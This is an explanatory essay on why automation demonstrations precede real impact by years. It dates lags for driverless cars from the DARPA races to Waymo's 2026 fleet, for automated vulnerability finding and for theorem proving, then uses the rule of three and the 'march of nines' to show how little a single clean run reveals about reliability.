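# Why dramatic automation demonstrations often precede real-world impact by years

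## What is being measured when people speak of a lag between demonstration and impact?

Automation means giving a machine a task that people used to do. Machines have often performed such tasks in widely publicized demonstrations years or even decades before the same ability changed anyone's ordinary work. Forecasters and historians of technology call this interval a lag, and they measure it from a named demonstration to a named level of use or effect. Past lags are among the few pieces of evidence for estimating whether a striking new demonstration will matter next year or in a generation. Driverless cars, automated hacking and automated theorem proving are three cases with well-documented beginnings.

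Between 2004 and 2007, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran three races for driverless cars. No vehicle finished the desert course in 2004, five finished a similar one in 2005, and six out of eleven finished a course through a mock town with other traffic in 2007 (DARPA, 2014). Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, now sells rides in driverless taxis.

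At DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, seven cyber reasoning systems (programs that find, prove and patch software flaws without human help) spent hours probing one another's software and repairing their own. Mayhem, entered by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won first place and $2 million (DARPA, 2016).

Automated theorem proving is the use of computers to search for mathematical proofs. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described the first well-known theorem-proving program, the Logic Theorist, in 1956. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. Nearly half a century later, Stephen Wolfram wrote in Wolfram Science's *Automated theorem proving* that no effort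 to automate theorem proving had achieved widespread success in mathematics.

### Six terms

A demonstration is a public or published showing that a machine can do a task at least once, under stated conditions. In the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, for example, five vehicles drove themselves over 132 miles of desert, on a course without city traffic.

An ability is deployed when people regularly use it and depend on the result. For example, a Phoenix resident might hail a Waymo car to get to work.

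Impact is a measurable change in the amount of work, who does it, its cost or the harm that comes with it. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives an example. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. Only the productivity estimate measures impact, because the 40% is just the share of adults who used the technology.

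Capability is what a system can do at its best or on some attempts. In 1996, EQP, a theorem prover that William McCune ran at Argonne National Laboratory, settled an algebra question that had been open since the 1930s. It did so after fourteen searches of several days each, with various settings, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Robbins equation*. One success was enough because anyone could check the proof and ignore the failed searches.

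Reliability is how often a system succeeds across all the situations where people use it. Epic, a maker of medical records software, sold hospitals a tool that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor report that in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who has not yet noticed the infection.

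Unattended use is operation in which no person checks each result or is ready to take over. Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) describes a clear example, in which members of the public ride in cars that no human driver controls from inside the vehicle or remotely. A system can also be deployed while people still attend it. Earlier in 2020, only 5–10% of Waymo's rides were fully driverless, and customers of its public service rode with an employee who monitored the trip. Those customers also depended on the cars, but Waymo was still paying a person to sit in each one.

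### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages between a technical advance and its effect on society. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, that improve what AI can do. Innovation is the development of products and applications that consumers and businesses can use. Diffusion is the social process through which more and more people and firms adopt those products. Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, gives an example from legal work. A new version of a language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

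The later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* divides diffusion again, separating the time people need to learn a tool from the changes in organisations and laws that its full use may require. Those changes often depend on many parties acting together. This makes four steps in all, each measured differently. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* like the essay, pair methods with benchmarks, products with "uplift studies" (trials of how much a tool helps people at real work), early adoption with surveys, and the final adaptation with economic indicators. A benchmark score is therefore evidence about invention, and using it to date an economic effect means skipping three steps.

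A demonstration normally comes at the invention stage and impact comes late in diffusion, so a single figure for the lag combines different kinds of work. For driverless taxis, the years between the 2007 race and the first rides open to everyone were spent mostly on making a product. Since then, companies have been spreading it from city to city while continuing to change it.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "deployment" to mean that a company has made an ability available to users, a weaker condition than regular use by people who depend on it. They summarize the distinction as "deployment is not diffusion". Their example is ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after the models' release, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. A lag measured to the release date would have been close to zero, even though regular use by most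 customers was still a long way off.

The boundaries between stages are also less clear than the definitions suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a loop in which better self-driving software allowed driving in more realistic conditions, which yielded better data, which improved the software. Safety limited how much each round could expand on the last, and the process took more than two decades. Early use was part of building the product, so any single date for the end of innovation is partly a convention.

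### How the dates change the answer

The length of the lag depends on which events mark its start and end. Waymo opened its fully driverless service to the general public in Phoenix on 8 October 2020 (Waymo, 2020), almost 13 years after DARPA's town race, the Urban Challenge, on 3 November 2007. The lag is exactly 15 years if it starts with the first race that any vehicle finished, on 8 October 2005 (DARPA, *Grand Challenge*). It is more than 22 years if it runs from the failed race of 13 March 2004 to October 2026, when Waymo had a fleet of about 4,000 vehicles (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

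None of these figures is wrong, but they answer different questions. The best vehicle in the 2004 race covered only 7.5 of 142 miles, so the race was not strictly a demonstration. It is a sensible starting point only for measuring how long an organised effort took to produce results. The 2007 race was much closer to a taxi's job than a desert run was, so it suits a question about taxis. Among the possible end points, October 2020 is when the first unattended service opened to anyone in one metropolitan area. The 2026 fleet is closer to impact. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September.

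Other choices widen the range further. The Star's *Waymo begins fully driverless rides for all Arizona customers* (2020) notes that a few hundred selected customers, under nondisclosure agreements, rode without safety drivers from the summer of 2019. Waymo counts an October 2015 trip by Steve Mahan, who is blind, as the world's first ride in a self-driving car on public roads. The lag from that trip to public service is only five years.

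The lag can also be measured to the goal of the races' funders, which had nothing to do with taxis. *DARPA Grand Challenge*, an article on the 2004 event, gives that goal as having one third of America's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The army still has no such fleet, so by this measure the lag has not ended.

The hacking contest presents the same choice of end date, but over a shorter period. A little over a year after Mayhem's win, CyberScoop's *The tech behind the DARPA Grand Challenge winner will now be used* reported a two-year Pentagon contract for its technology. That contract mostly paid for prototyping, so a stricter end date is April 2020, when the Pentagon awarded the company behind Mayhem a five-year, $45 million contract (Eversden, 2020, *DIU awards $45M contract for weapon systems cybersecurity*).

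A demanding reader might instead count impact only once machine-found flaws lead to repairs in software that the public uses. The AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected organisations search important software with its Mythos model, and it keeps a public ledger of flaws in open-source code. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), that ledger showed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes at the start of November. The 217 is a minimum because, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, the ledger omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco make quietly in their own products.

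The start date is also debatable. In 2016 the programs worked on software that DARPA had commissioned for the contest. DARPA reports that entrants in a successor contest in 2025 found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, and also found 18 real flaws in open-source projects. Someone interested in real software has reason to measure the lag from 2025 instead.

For theorem proving, the length of the lag changes by forty years depending on which demonstration counts as the start. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, describes the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program, as an early concrete demonstration of automated proof discovery. But the Logic Theorist worked on textbook theorems, while *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) announced that EQP had automatically proved a theorem that had defeated mathematicians. The 1976 computer proof of the four colour theorem, which *Notes on Generative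 AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) places in the same early era, is a weaker candidate for the start because the computer worked through a huge number of cases inside an argument that two mathematicians had designed.

Engineers could say the lag for theorem proving ended early, since *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes its established role in checking floating-point firmware, where highly trained experts use it. Use in mathematics came later. *Anatomy of a Formal Proof* (2024) lists important new results that mathematicians had verified in Lean, software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, before journal referees approved them.

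A small count from September 2026 gives some evidence of broader use. Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, opened every new paper posted to a preprint server in two fields over five days. He found that 53 of the 152 papers (34.9%) disclosed using AI for the mathematics itself (De Bie, 2026, *On AI statements in mathematics papers*). Another 85 had no statement either way, so the true share is probably higher.

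| Case | Earlier start | Later start | Earlier end | Later end | Range of lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | October 2005: vehicles finish a desert race | November 2007: vehicles finish a race in traffic | October 2020: driverless rides open to the public in Phoenix | October 2026: about 4,000 Waymo vehicles | 13 to 21 years |
| Automated hacking | August 2016: contest on purpose-built software | 2025: contest on open-source projects | April 2020: five-year Pentagon contract for Mayhem | November 2026: 217 fixes on Anthropic's ledger | about 1 to 10 years |
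| Theorem proving | June 1956: Logic Theorist | October 1996: EQP | 2024: new results verified in Lean ahead of referees | September 2026: about a third of sampled papers disclose AI use for the mathematics | 28 to 70 years |

Some of these pairs are poorly matched. The Pentagon's 2020 contract came five years before the 2025 contest, so the table leaves out that pair because its lag would be negative. In the mathematical row, the 1956 and 1996 programs found proofs, Lean in 2024 was mostly used to check proofs that people had found, and the authors in De Bie's sample were using generative AI, a different technology from either. A lag of 70 years is fair for the goal of having machines help with research mathematics, but it is a poor estimate of how long any one invention took to spread.

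The later end dates also share a bias, because they are the dates on which somebody counted. Waymo passed its first thousand cars some time before a reporter wrote about 4,000, and a third of papers in those two fields may have involved AI months before De Bie checked. Lags that end at a count are therefore upper limits on the time it took to reach that level.

### What a forecaster can use

"It took years" is true of all three cases but almost useless for prediction. A forecaster needs to know which events mark the start and end of the lag. Otherwise two people can agree that driverless taxis took years while one means five and the other means 22, and neither can tell whether the lag has started for a new technology.

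A milestone that is easy to date may have little to do with anyone's job. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that forecasters avoid ambiguity by defining milestones as narrow skills. For example, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity" is decided by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, so everyone will be able to agree on the day a machine passes.

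The scale of deployment chosen as the end point matters as much. A prediction of "driverless taxis by 2020" came true in part of Arizona, but not near most people who might have read it. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo's public service covered 14 cities by September 2026. Measuring to that wider deployment gives a longer lag.

Forecasters need to know what caused a lag to apply it to the next case, but the cause is the hardest part to establish. David Brumley, ForAllSecure's chief executive, told Eversden that a contest entry "really only has to work for the developers", whereas a product has to install at one unfamiliar site after another. If installation took up most of the four years between Mayhem's contest and the 2020 contract, a tool that customers reach through a web browser would avoid much of that delay, and a four-year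 forecast for it would be too long. If the time instead went on making Mayhem work on ordinary software, browser access would not shorten the delay, and four years might be too short.

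## Why did it take so long to get from the DARPA races to driverless taxis?

Between the 2007 race and October 2020, when Waymo first opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix, engineers had to solve problems that the races had left out and gather enough evidence to justify removing the driver. Maps, permits and money mattered more after 2020, when they affected how quickly the service could spread to other cities.

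### Long drives before the races

Cars had already covered long distances with little human help a decade earlier. In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, robotics researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in Navlab 5, a Pontiac minivan that steered itself. Its program found the centre of the lane from video of painted markings, road edges, ruts and the car ahead. The van steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%, according to The Robot Report. The researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5* page.

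Later that year a German group under Ernst Dickmanns sent VaMP, a converted Mercedes, from Munich to Odense in Denmark. VaMP controlled its speed as well as its steering, and reached 180 km/h on an empty stretch of Autobahn. Dickmanns (2015), in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving*, reports that it drove more than 1,600 km automatically, about 95% of the distance attempted. The longest stretch without human help was close to 160 km. A safety driver sat at the wheel throughout, started every lane change by switching on the indicator, and, at top speed, watched for distant obstacles.

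The self-driving car VaMP could not handle construction sites. German road crews lay yellow lines over the usual white ones, and the two colours look the same in black-and-white camera images. The software shut down and failed again after each automatic reset, so the safety driver had to take over until the site ended. The vision equipment also cost more than the car.

Twenty years later the car-parts maker Delphi sent an Audi 3,400 miles across the United States. It steered itself 99% of the time, and the drivers took control only in very tricky places such as a construction zone (Durbin, 2015, *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip*). The automatic share had risen by about one percentage point in two decades. That share is a poor guide to how close a car is to working as a driverless taxi, because the other 1% was still 34 miles in which a car with nobody at the wheel would have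 been stuck or dangerous.

### What the three races tested

On 13 March 2004, fifteen vehicles set out on a 142-mile route through the Mojave Desert. DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest to finish within ten hours. The best vehicle covered about 7 miles before it took a hairpin bend too fast. According to a magazine account quoted in DARPA's report to Congress (DARPA, 2006), one of the others hit a fence, another went into reverse after encountering some sagebrush, and some never moved.

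DARPA screened 195 applicants for the 2005 race through videos, site visits and eight days of trials, and let 23 vehicles start. It showed the teams the exact 132-mile route only two hours before they left. The course had more than 50 sharp turns, several tunnels, a steep pass with a sheer drop on one side, and speed limits of 10 to 40 mph. Four vehicles finished within the ten-hour limit, and Stanford University's Stanley won at an average of 19.1 mph. A fifth finisher, a 30,000-pound truck called TerraMax, stopped in the desert at sunset and completed the route the next morning.

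A DARPA crew followed each vehicle with a remote stop switch, and the race had no other traffic. Chris Urmson, who worked on the Carnegie Mellon entries and later helped to lead Google's project, points out in *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles* that Stanley overtook a Carnegie Mellon vehicle only after the organisers had paused the other vehicle.

The 2007 race took place on a closed air base in Victorville, California, over a route that DARPA described as 60 miles long. The cars had to obey traffic rules, merge, park and take turns at four-way stops, at up to 30 mph. Eleven robots shared the roads with about fifty human-driven cars. Six robots finished, led by Carnegie Mellon's Boss, which averaged about 14 mph, according to The Engineer's *Boss wins the race*.

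All six finishers had problems on the way. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) reports that three of them, from Cornell, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania, needed some human intervention. The other three made mistakes. Boss twice treated a clear road as blocked, made a U-turn and drove two unnecessary miles. Stanford's second entry, Junior, repeated a loop of the course because of a software bug, and a satellite-positioning error sent Virginia Tech's car partly off the road for short periods. Boss's error-recovery software activated 17 times, about once every three miles, although an onlooker would have noticed only three of those episodes.

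Urmson and colleagues also list what the course lacked: pedestrians, traffic lights, aggressive drivers and bumper-to-bumper traffic. It had no cyclists either, and professionals drove the other cars. The winner finished early in the afternoon of a dry desert day, so the race didn't test driving in darkness or rain. Anyone who took the result as evidence that city taxis were close had to assume that handling each of these conditions would take only modest extra work.

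Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team and then started Google's self-driving car project, wrote in *Toward Robotic Cars* that the systems were "still far too unreliable for practical use" and that their parts would have to become orders of magnitude more reliable. He also noted that none of the races had tested how a car handles lanes that road crews have moved or closed.

### From Google's first thousand miles to paying passengers

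Google began its self-driving car project in 2009 with about a dozen engineers and a Toyota Prius carrying off-the-shelf sensors. The company's founders set the team ten difficult 100-mile routes in California, each to be driven without human intervention. The team completed the first by December 2009 and the last in mid-2010, according to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020). By October 2010 the cars had covered about 140,000 miles with occasional human help and a little over 1,000 miles, less than 1% of the total, with none (Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, 2010).

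When Waymo released footage of those drives a decade later, it said that demonstration videos are fun to make and that the hard part is scaling up to millions of safe rides.

In October 2015, Steve Mahan rode alone through a neighbourhood in Austin, Texas, in a two-seater car called Firefly, which had no steering wheel or pedals and could not exceed 25 mph. Waymo's *From post-it note to prototype* (2017) describes the trip as the only one of its kind in that car. The ride showed that Google would trust the car for a single slow trip on chosen streets, but not that it would trust the car with any passenger on any day. The company retired the Firefly in 2017.

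Waymo then moved to an initial fleet of 600 Chrysler minivans, began carrying selected residents of the Phoenix area, and ran some of the vans with nobody at the wheel. In December 2018 it started charging for rides, which it offered to hundreds of existing test riders in cars supervised by trained drivers (Waymo, 2018). The public could not ride without a driver until almost two years later. The launch of the paid service showed that people would pay for rides, but it gave little evidence of whether the cars could operate without staff.

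The opening in October 2020 also had limits. Waymo was willing to run cars with no one in the driver's seat in a smaller part of Phoenix than its cars could cover under supervision. It planned to bring back cars with trained staff later that year, partly to serve a larger area.

Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, moved faster but fared worse. In August 2023 California's utilities commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver there hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

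California suspended Cruise's permits after a crash (KQED). Cruise later agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for lying about the crash, according to AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024). In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, after investing more than $10 billion since 2016 (Reuters, 2024, *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business*). GM cited growing competition and the time and resources that expansion would take. The crash probably mattered as well, but Cruise's handling of regulators makes it hard to say how much of the damage came from the driving software.

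### Forecasts and what happened

The best-known forecasts came from people running projects. In September 2012, at the signing of California's law on self-driving cars, Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience the technology within five years. In a March 2015 talk, Urmson, who by then led Google's project, said his eldest son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure he would not need one.

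Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, made bolder predictions than either. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

Two less famous forecasts were more accurate. In October 2010, Thrun said deployment was more than eight years away, according to Robohub's *Google self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010). In Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015), Pomerleau recalled that in 1995 his group had expected full autonomy in 10 to 20 years. In the same article, he estimated that commercially available vehicles were five or ten more years away.

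| Forecaster and date | Forecast | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Pomerleau's group, 1995 | Full autonomy by 2005–2015 | One ride without a driver, in October 2015 |
| Thrun, October 2010 | Deployment after October 2018 | Paid rides with supervising drivers in December 2018, driverless rides for the public in October 2020 |
| Brin, September 2012 | Ordinary people can experience it by September 2017 | Selected Phoenix residents could ride in test vans |
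| Urmson, March 2015 (a goal) | No need for a licence by about September 2019 | A few hundred people in one metropolitan area could ride without a driver |
| Pomerleau, July 2015 | Commercial vehicles by 2020–2025 | Driverless service open to the public in Phoenix from October 2020 |
| Musk, October 2016 | Coast-to-coast Tesla drive by the end of 2017 | No such drive |
| Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | None |

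Brin's forecast was right if riding in a test van counts as experiencing the technology, but three years too early if the van must have no driver. Thrun gave only a minimum time, so slow progress could not prove him wrong. Pomerleau recalled his 1995 figure twenty years later, and people tend to remember their forecasts as better than they were. Even so, all the forecasts that missed were too early. Brin, Urmson and Musk were speaking in public for companies that gained from optimism, whereas Thrun and Pomerleau were describing how far they thought the field had to go.

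### What filled the years

The cars' perception systems had to be rebuilt first. In 2007 Boss recorded stationary obstacles as occupied cells in a grid without trying to identify them. Junior found moving objects by comparing successive laser scans for places that had changed from empty to occupied. Both methods suited a course where only cars moved. On a city street, such a grid represents a post and a child waiting at the kerb in much the same way, even though the child may step into the road.

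Urmson and colleagues expected machine learning to be the best way to deal with many of the remaining problems, because the models required were too complicated to write by hand. Strong support for this came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the leading image-recognition contest with a deep neural network, a program whose many layers learn from labelled examples. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Dmitri Dolgov, a co-founder of Google's car project, said in 2018 that deep networks had cut the project's error rate for detecting pedestrians a hundredfold within months.

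That figure comes from a company and covers only one task. But if pedestrian detection improved so much in months, perception can explain a good part of the wait until the mid-2010s and rather less of the wait after that.

Rare situations remained a problem for longer. Construction zones stopped VaMP in 1995, were on Thrun's list of untested problems after the races, and still made Delphi's drivers take the wheel in 2015. Each site is laid out differently, so solving one does not solve the next. The Cruise crash involved an even rarer situation. An engineer might plan for a pedestrian in the road and for pulling over after a collision without ever testing the two together.

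Rare failures are also worse for a fleet than for a single driver, because every car runs the same software. In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling at an odd angle, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo recalled the software in 444 vehicles. Two human drivers might have made the same mistake, but for different reasons, and correcting one would not have helped the other.

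Rare events do not explain the whole delay before 2020, however. In August 2018, four months before the paid service began, Waymo's cars were reportedly having trouble with two everyday manoeuvres, turning and merging into heavy traffic (SiliconANGLE, 2020, *Waymo to open its driverless ride-hailing service to the public in Arizona*). The 2007 race had included merging on a closed base, but eleven years later that ability had not carried over to busy roads.

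Companies had to show that driverless cars were safe as well as make them safe. Serious crashes are so rare that a few thousand miles without one provide almost no evidence of how often they would happen, so a company could have a car that was safe enough without knowing it. In 2009 Urmson and colleagues wrote that neither systems engineering nor automated software checking could yet validate machines this complex. Waymo addressed the problem by expanding access in steps, from one passenger to a few hundred and then to the public, and each step took a year or more.

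Dolgov, now Waymo's co-chief executive, puts most weight on this cause. Asked about cars that could drive anywhere, he said the obstacle was less technical capability than building confidence that the technology could reliably handle any situation (The Michigan Engineer, 2025, *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses "prescience and patience"*). An executive has a reason to describe the technology as nearly finished. His distinction is also hard to apply, because engineers find and fix failures during the same miles that build confidence. In the same interview, he said every breakthrough had revealed a new layer of complexity.

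The service arrived one city at a time because it needed maps. Satellite positioning can be wrong by a metre or more, enough to put a car in the wrong lane. Junior corrected this by matching the lane markings in its laser scans to a stored map, which reduced the error to a few centimetres. DARPA had supplied the teams with a map of the course. Google had to make its own maps, and by about 2014 it was mapping whole cities, according to Urmson.

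The timing of Waymo's expansion does not fit well with the idea that mapping sets the pace. In June 2025, almost five years after the Phoenix opening, Waymo served the public in four metropolitan areas. By September 2026, Compton counted 14 cities. Waymo may have become much faster at mapping, mapping may never have been the slow part, or the software may now need less adjustment to each new place, which would be a gain in ability.

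Regulation does little to explain why Waymo's public service did not open until October 2020, although the evidence is mixed. Google completed its ten routes before any state licensed such tests. Nevada issued the first licence in May 2012 and California followed in September 2014 (Carscoops). Arizona's rules were light, yet Waymo took about three years there to get from its first cars with nobody at the wheel to a public service.

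Regulation explains more of the delay in California. The state's utilities commission approved Waymo's expansion into San Diego and Sacramento in mid-August 2026, and public rides in San Diego began at the start of September. The gap of about two weeks suggests that Waymo was ready and waiting for the permit. California also stopped Cruise's service in the state altogether.

Cost mattered more as driverless cars moved from races toward commercial use. Boss carried 17 sensors and ten computers, and the rotating laser on its roof was a type that sold for about $75,000. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in January 2017 that the company had cut the price of such a sensor by about 90% by building its own. Around that time, engineers were still telling reporters that the technology was neither good enough nor affordable enough for wide use (Freeman, 2017, *The long road to autonomous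 vehicles*).

Waymo, however, had its 600 minivans three years before it let the public ride in them without a driver, so it did not lack vehicles in those years. Cost better explains which companies survived. General Motors said it could not justify the time and money needed to expand Cruise (Mathews, 2024, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*), while Google's parent company kept paying for Waymo.

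### The position in late 2026

Waymo does not publish exact fleet figures for each city. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates from the start of September. The estimates for the named cities add up to at least 3,600 cars, which is consistent with the later report of about 4,000.

| Metropolitan area | Cars | Service area (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | more than 1,200 | more than 860 |
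| Los Angeles | more than 900 | more than 310 |
| Phoenix | more than 500 | more than 900 |
| Austin | more than 300 | more than 390 |
| Atlanta | more than 200 | more than 260 |
| Miami | more than 200 | 260 |
| Nashville | more than 100 | 155 |
| Dallas | 100 | 130 |

Orlando and Houston had more than 50 cars each, and Denver and San Antonio had dozens. More than half of the fleet was in San Francisco and Los Angeles. In most of the other cities, residents could ride without a driver, but the service was too small to have changed how people travel there.

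The best data come from California, which requires Waymo to report its operations. Using the state's figures for the third quarter of 2026, Hubbard calculates that Waymo gave a record number of rides there in September, about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier. But the quarter's total of 4.08 million rides was 3% lower than the previous quarter's.

Hubbard links the dip to Waymo's withdrawal from freeways, which began in the spring and lasted more than two months, until the end of July. In July and August, Waymo's California rides averaged about 288,000 a week, 9% below June. The withdrawal came nearly six years after the Phoenix opening. Navlab 5 and VaMP had looked capable on freeways in 1995, and Thrun had called freeways by far the easiest place for a robot to drive. Staying in lane may be easiest there, but a failure at freeway speed does far more harm than one at 25 mph.

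In the same quarter, 47.9% of Waymo's 33.3 million miles in California carried no passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Taxis always drive some empty miles to reach their next customer, but driving with no ride assigned grew fastest, rising by half. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that the partial return to freeways may have left cars badly placed. The data do not show which explanation is right. Rides are a safer measure of impact than total miles, which can rise while the service carries fewer people.

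The cars still need people to help when they cannot resolve a situation. The car stops, and a member of Waymo's remote staff looks at its camera images and advises it, for example on which lane is closed. Waymo says the car keeps control and nobody steers it remotely. According to the state's data, there were 161,824 such stops in the quarter, about 4 for every 100 rides, or roughly one every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the remote work is growing as fast as the driving.

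By comparison, *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that Cruise's staff had to assist its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Waymo and Cruise may not count assistance in the same way, but a gap of at least 40 times is too large for definitions alone to explain. Waymo has removed most of the human labour from its trips, and staff in an office now do the rest.

Over the same period, Waymo's reported collisions in California fell from 291 in the second quarter to 201 in the third, although it drove 18% more miles. The third-quarter rate was 6.0 per million miles, and the state's count includes even slight contact.

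Tesla has moved much more slowly than Musk forecast. It opened its first robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying an employee in the front passenger seat. That launch was more like Waymo's 2018 paid service than Waymo's 2020 service.

Waymo's closest rival in scale was Apollo Go, run by the Chinese search company Baidu. Baidu reported that the service gave 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, about three times as many as a year before. Apollo Go had no part in the DARPA races and began in different cities under different regulators, yet it reached large numbers of driverless rides within a few years of Waymo. That makes it less likely that one company's caution or one country's rules caused the long wait.

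## How much does one successful run say about reliability?

No car covered the 60 miles of DARPA's 2007 race without a mistake, but even a perfect run would have provided only limited evidence of reliability. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate that limit. If a system gets through n trials with no failure, then with 95% confidence its true failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

### What a clean run rules out

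The rule estimates the highest failure rate at which a system would still have a 5% chance of completing n trials without a failure. If each trial has a chance p of failing, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If each mile counts as a trial, 60 clean miles put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3/60, or one failure per 20 miles. The run can rule out only rates higher than that. A car that fails every 100 miles on average would still finish cleanly about 55% of the time, so a clean finish barely distinguishes it from a car that fails every million miles.

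The rule also assumes that the observer picked the car before the start. Eleven cars entered the 2007 race. If each had only a 10% chance of a clean run, there was a 69% chance that at least one would succeed, and people would have talked about that car afterwards.

Human drivers in the United States had 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles in 2013, according to *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the research institute RAND. That is about one reported crash every 526,000 miles. A race completed without a failure is still consistent with a failure rate some 26,000 times higher.

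*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. The calculation is the rule of three with the exact value, −ln(0.05) = 2.996, in place of 3. Dividing 2.996 by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The same calculation gives much shorter times for less serious events.

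| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars driving nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | about 4 weeks |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | about 9 weeks |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |

Evidence about crashes arrives quickly but is easy to misread. Waymo's rate in California is 6.0 collisions per million miles and the human figure is 1.9, but the two are not directly comparable because California counts slight contact that human drivers seldom report to the police.

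The 275 million figure also applies only if no one dies in those miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. In 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to GlobalSpec. Even with no deaths in those miles, by the rule of three the death rate could still have been as high as about 200 times the human one.

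A larger fleet accumulates the required miles sooner. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among system-safety specialists, Jones (2025) asked why the calculation should assume only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driving for an hour on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Waymo would pass 275 million miles in California alone in about two years. But a company gets a fleet that size by deploying the cars, so most of this evidence comes after the decision to deploy, which it should have informed. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release.

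### Long chains and the march of nines

A long drive and a day's work at a computer both consist of many small decisions. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per step, it completes them 90% of the time, and it needs 99.99% per step to finish 99 out of 100 such jobs. A short demonstration hides most of this unreliability, because a system that is 99% reliable per step gets through ten steps without an error about nine times out of ten.

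Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and ran computer vision at Tesla, called improving reliability a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Karpathy said each additional nine takes about the same amount of work, and guessed that Tesla had gained two or three in his five years there. He also recalled a perfect ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014, which made him think the product was very close.

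His ride was one success, which is enough for a demonstration, but a product has to work on nearly every attempt. Suppose a system succeeds 60% of the time, with each attempt independent of the others. A team that films five attempts and shows the best one has a 99% chance of recording a success, while a customer who needs all five to work has an 8% chance of getting that, so the two can honestly disagree about whether the system works.

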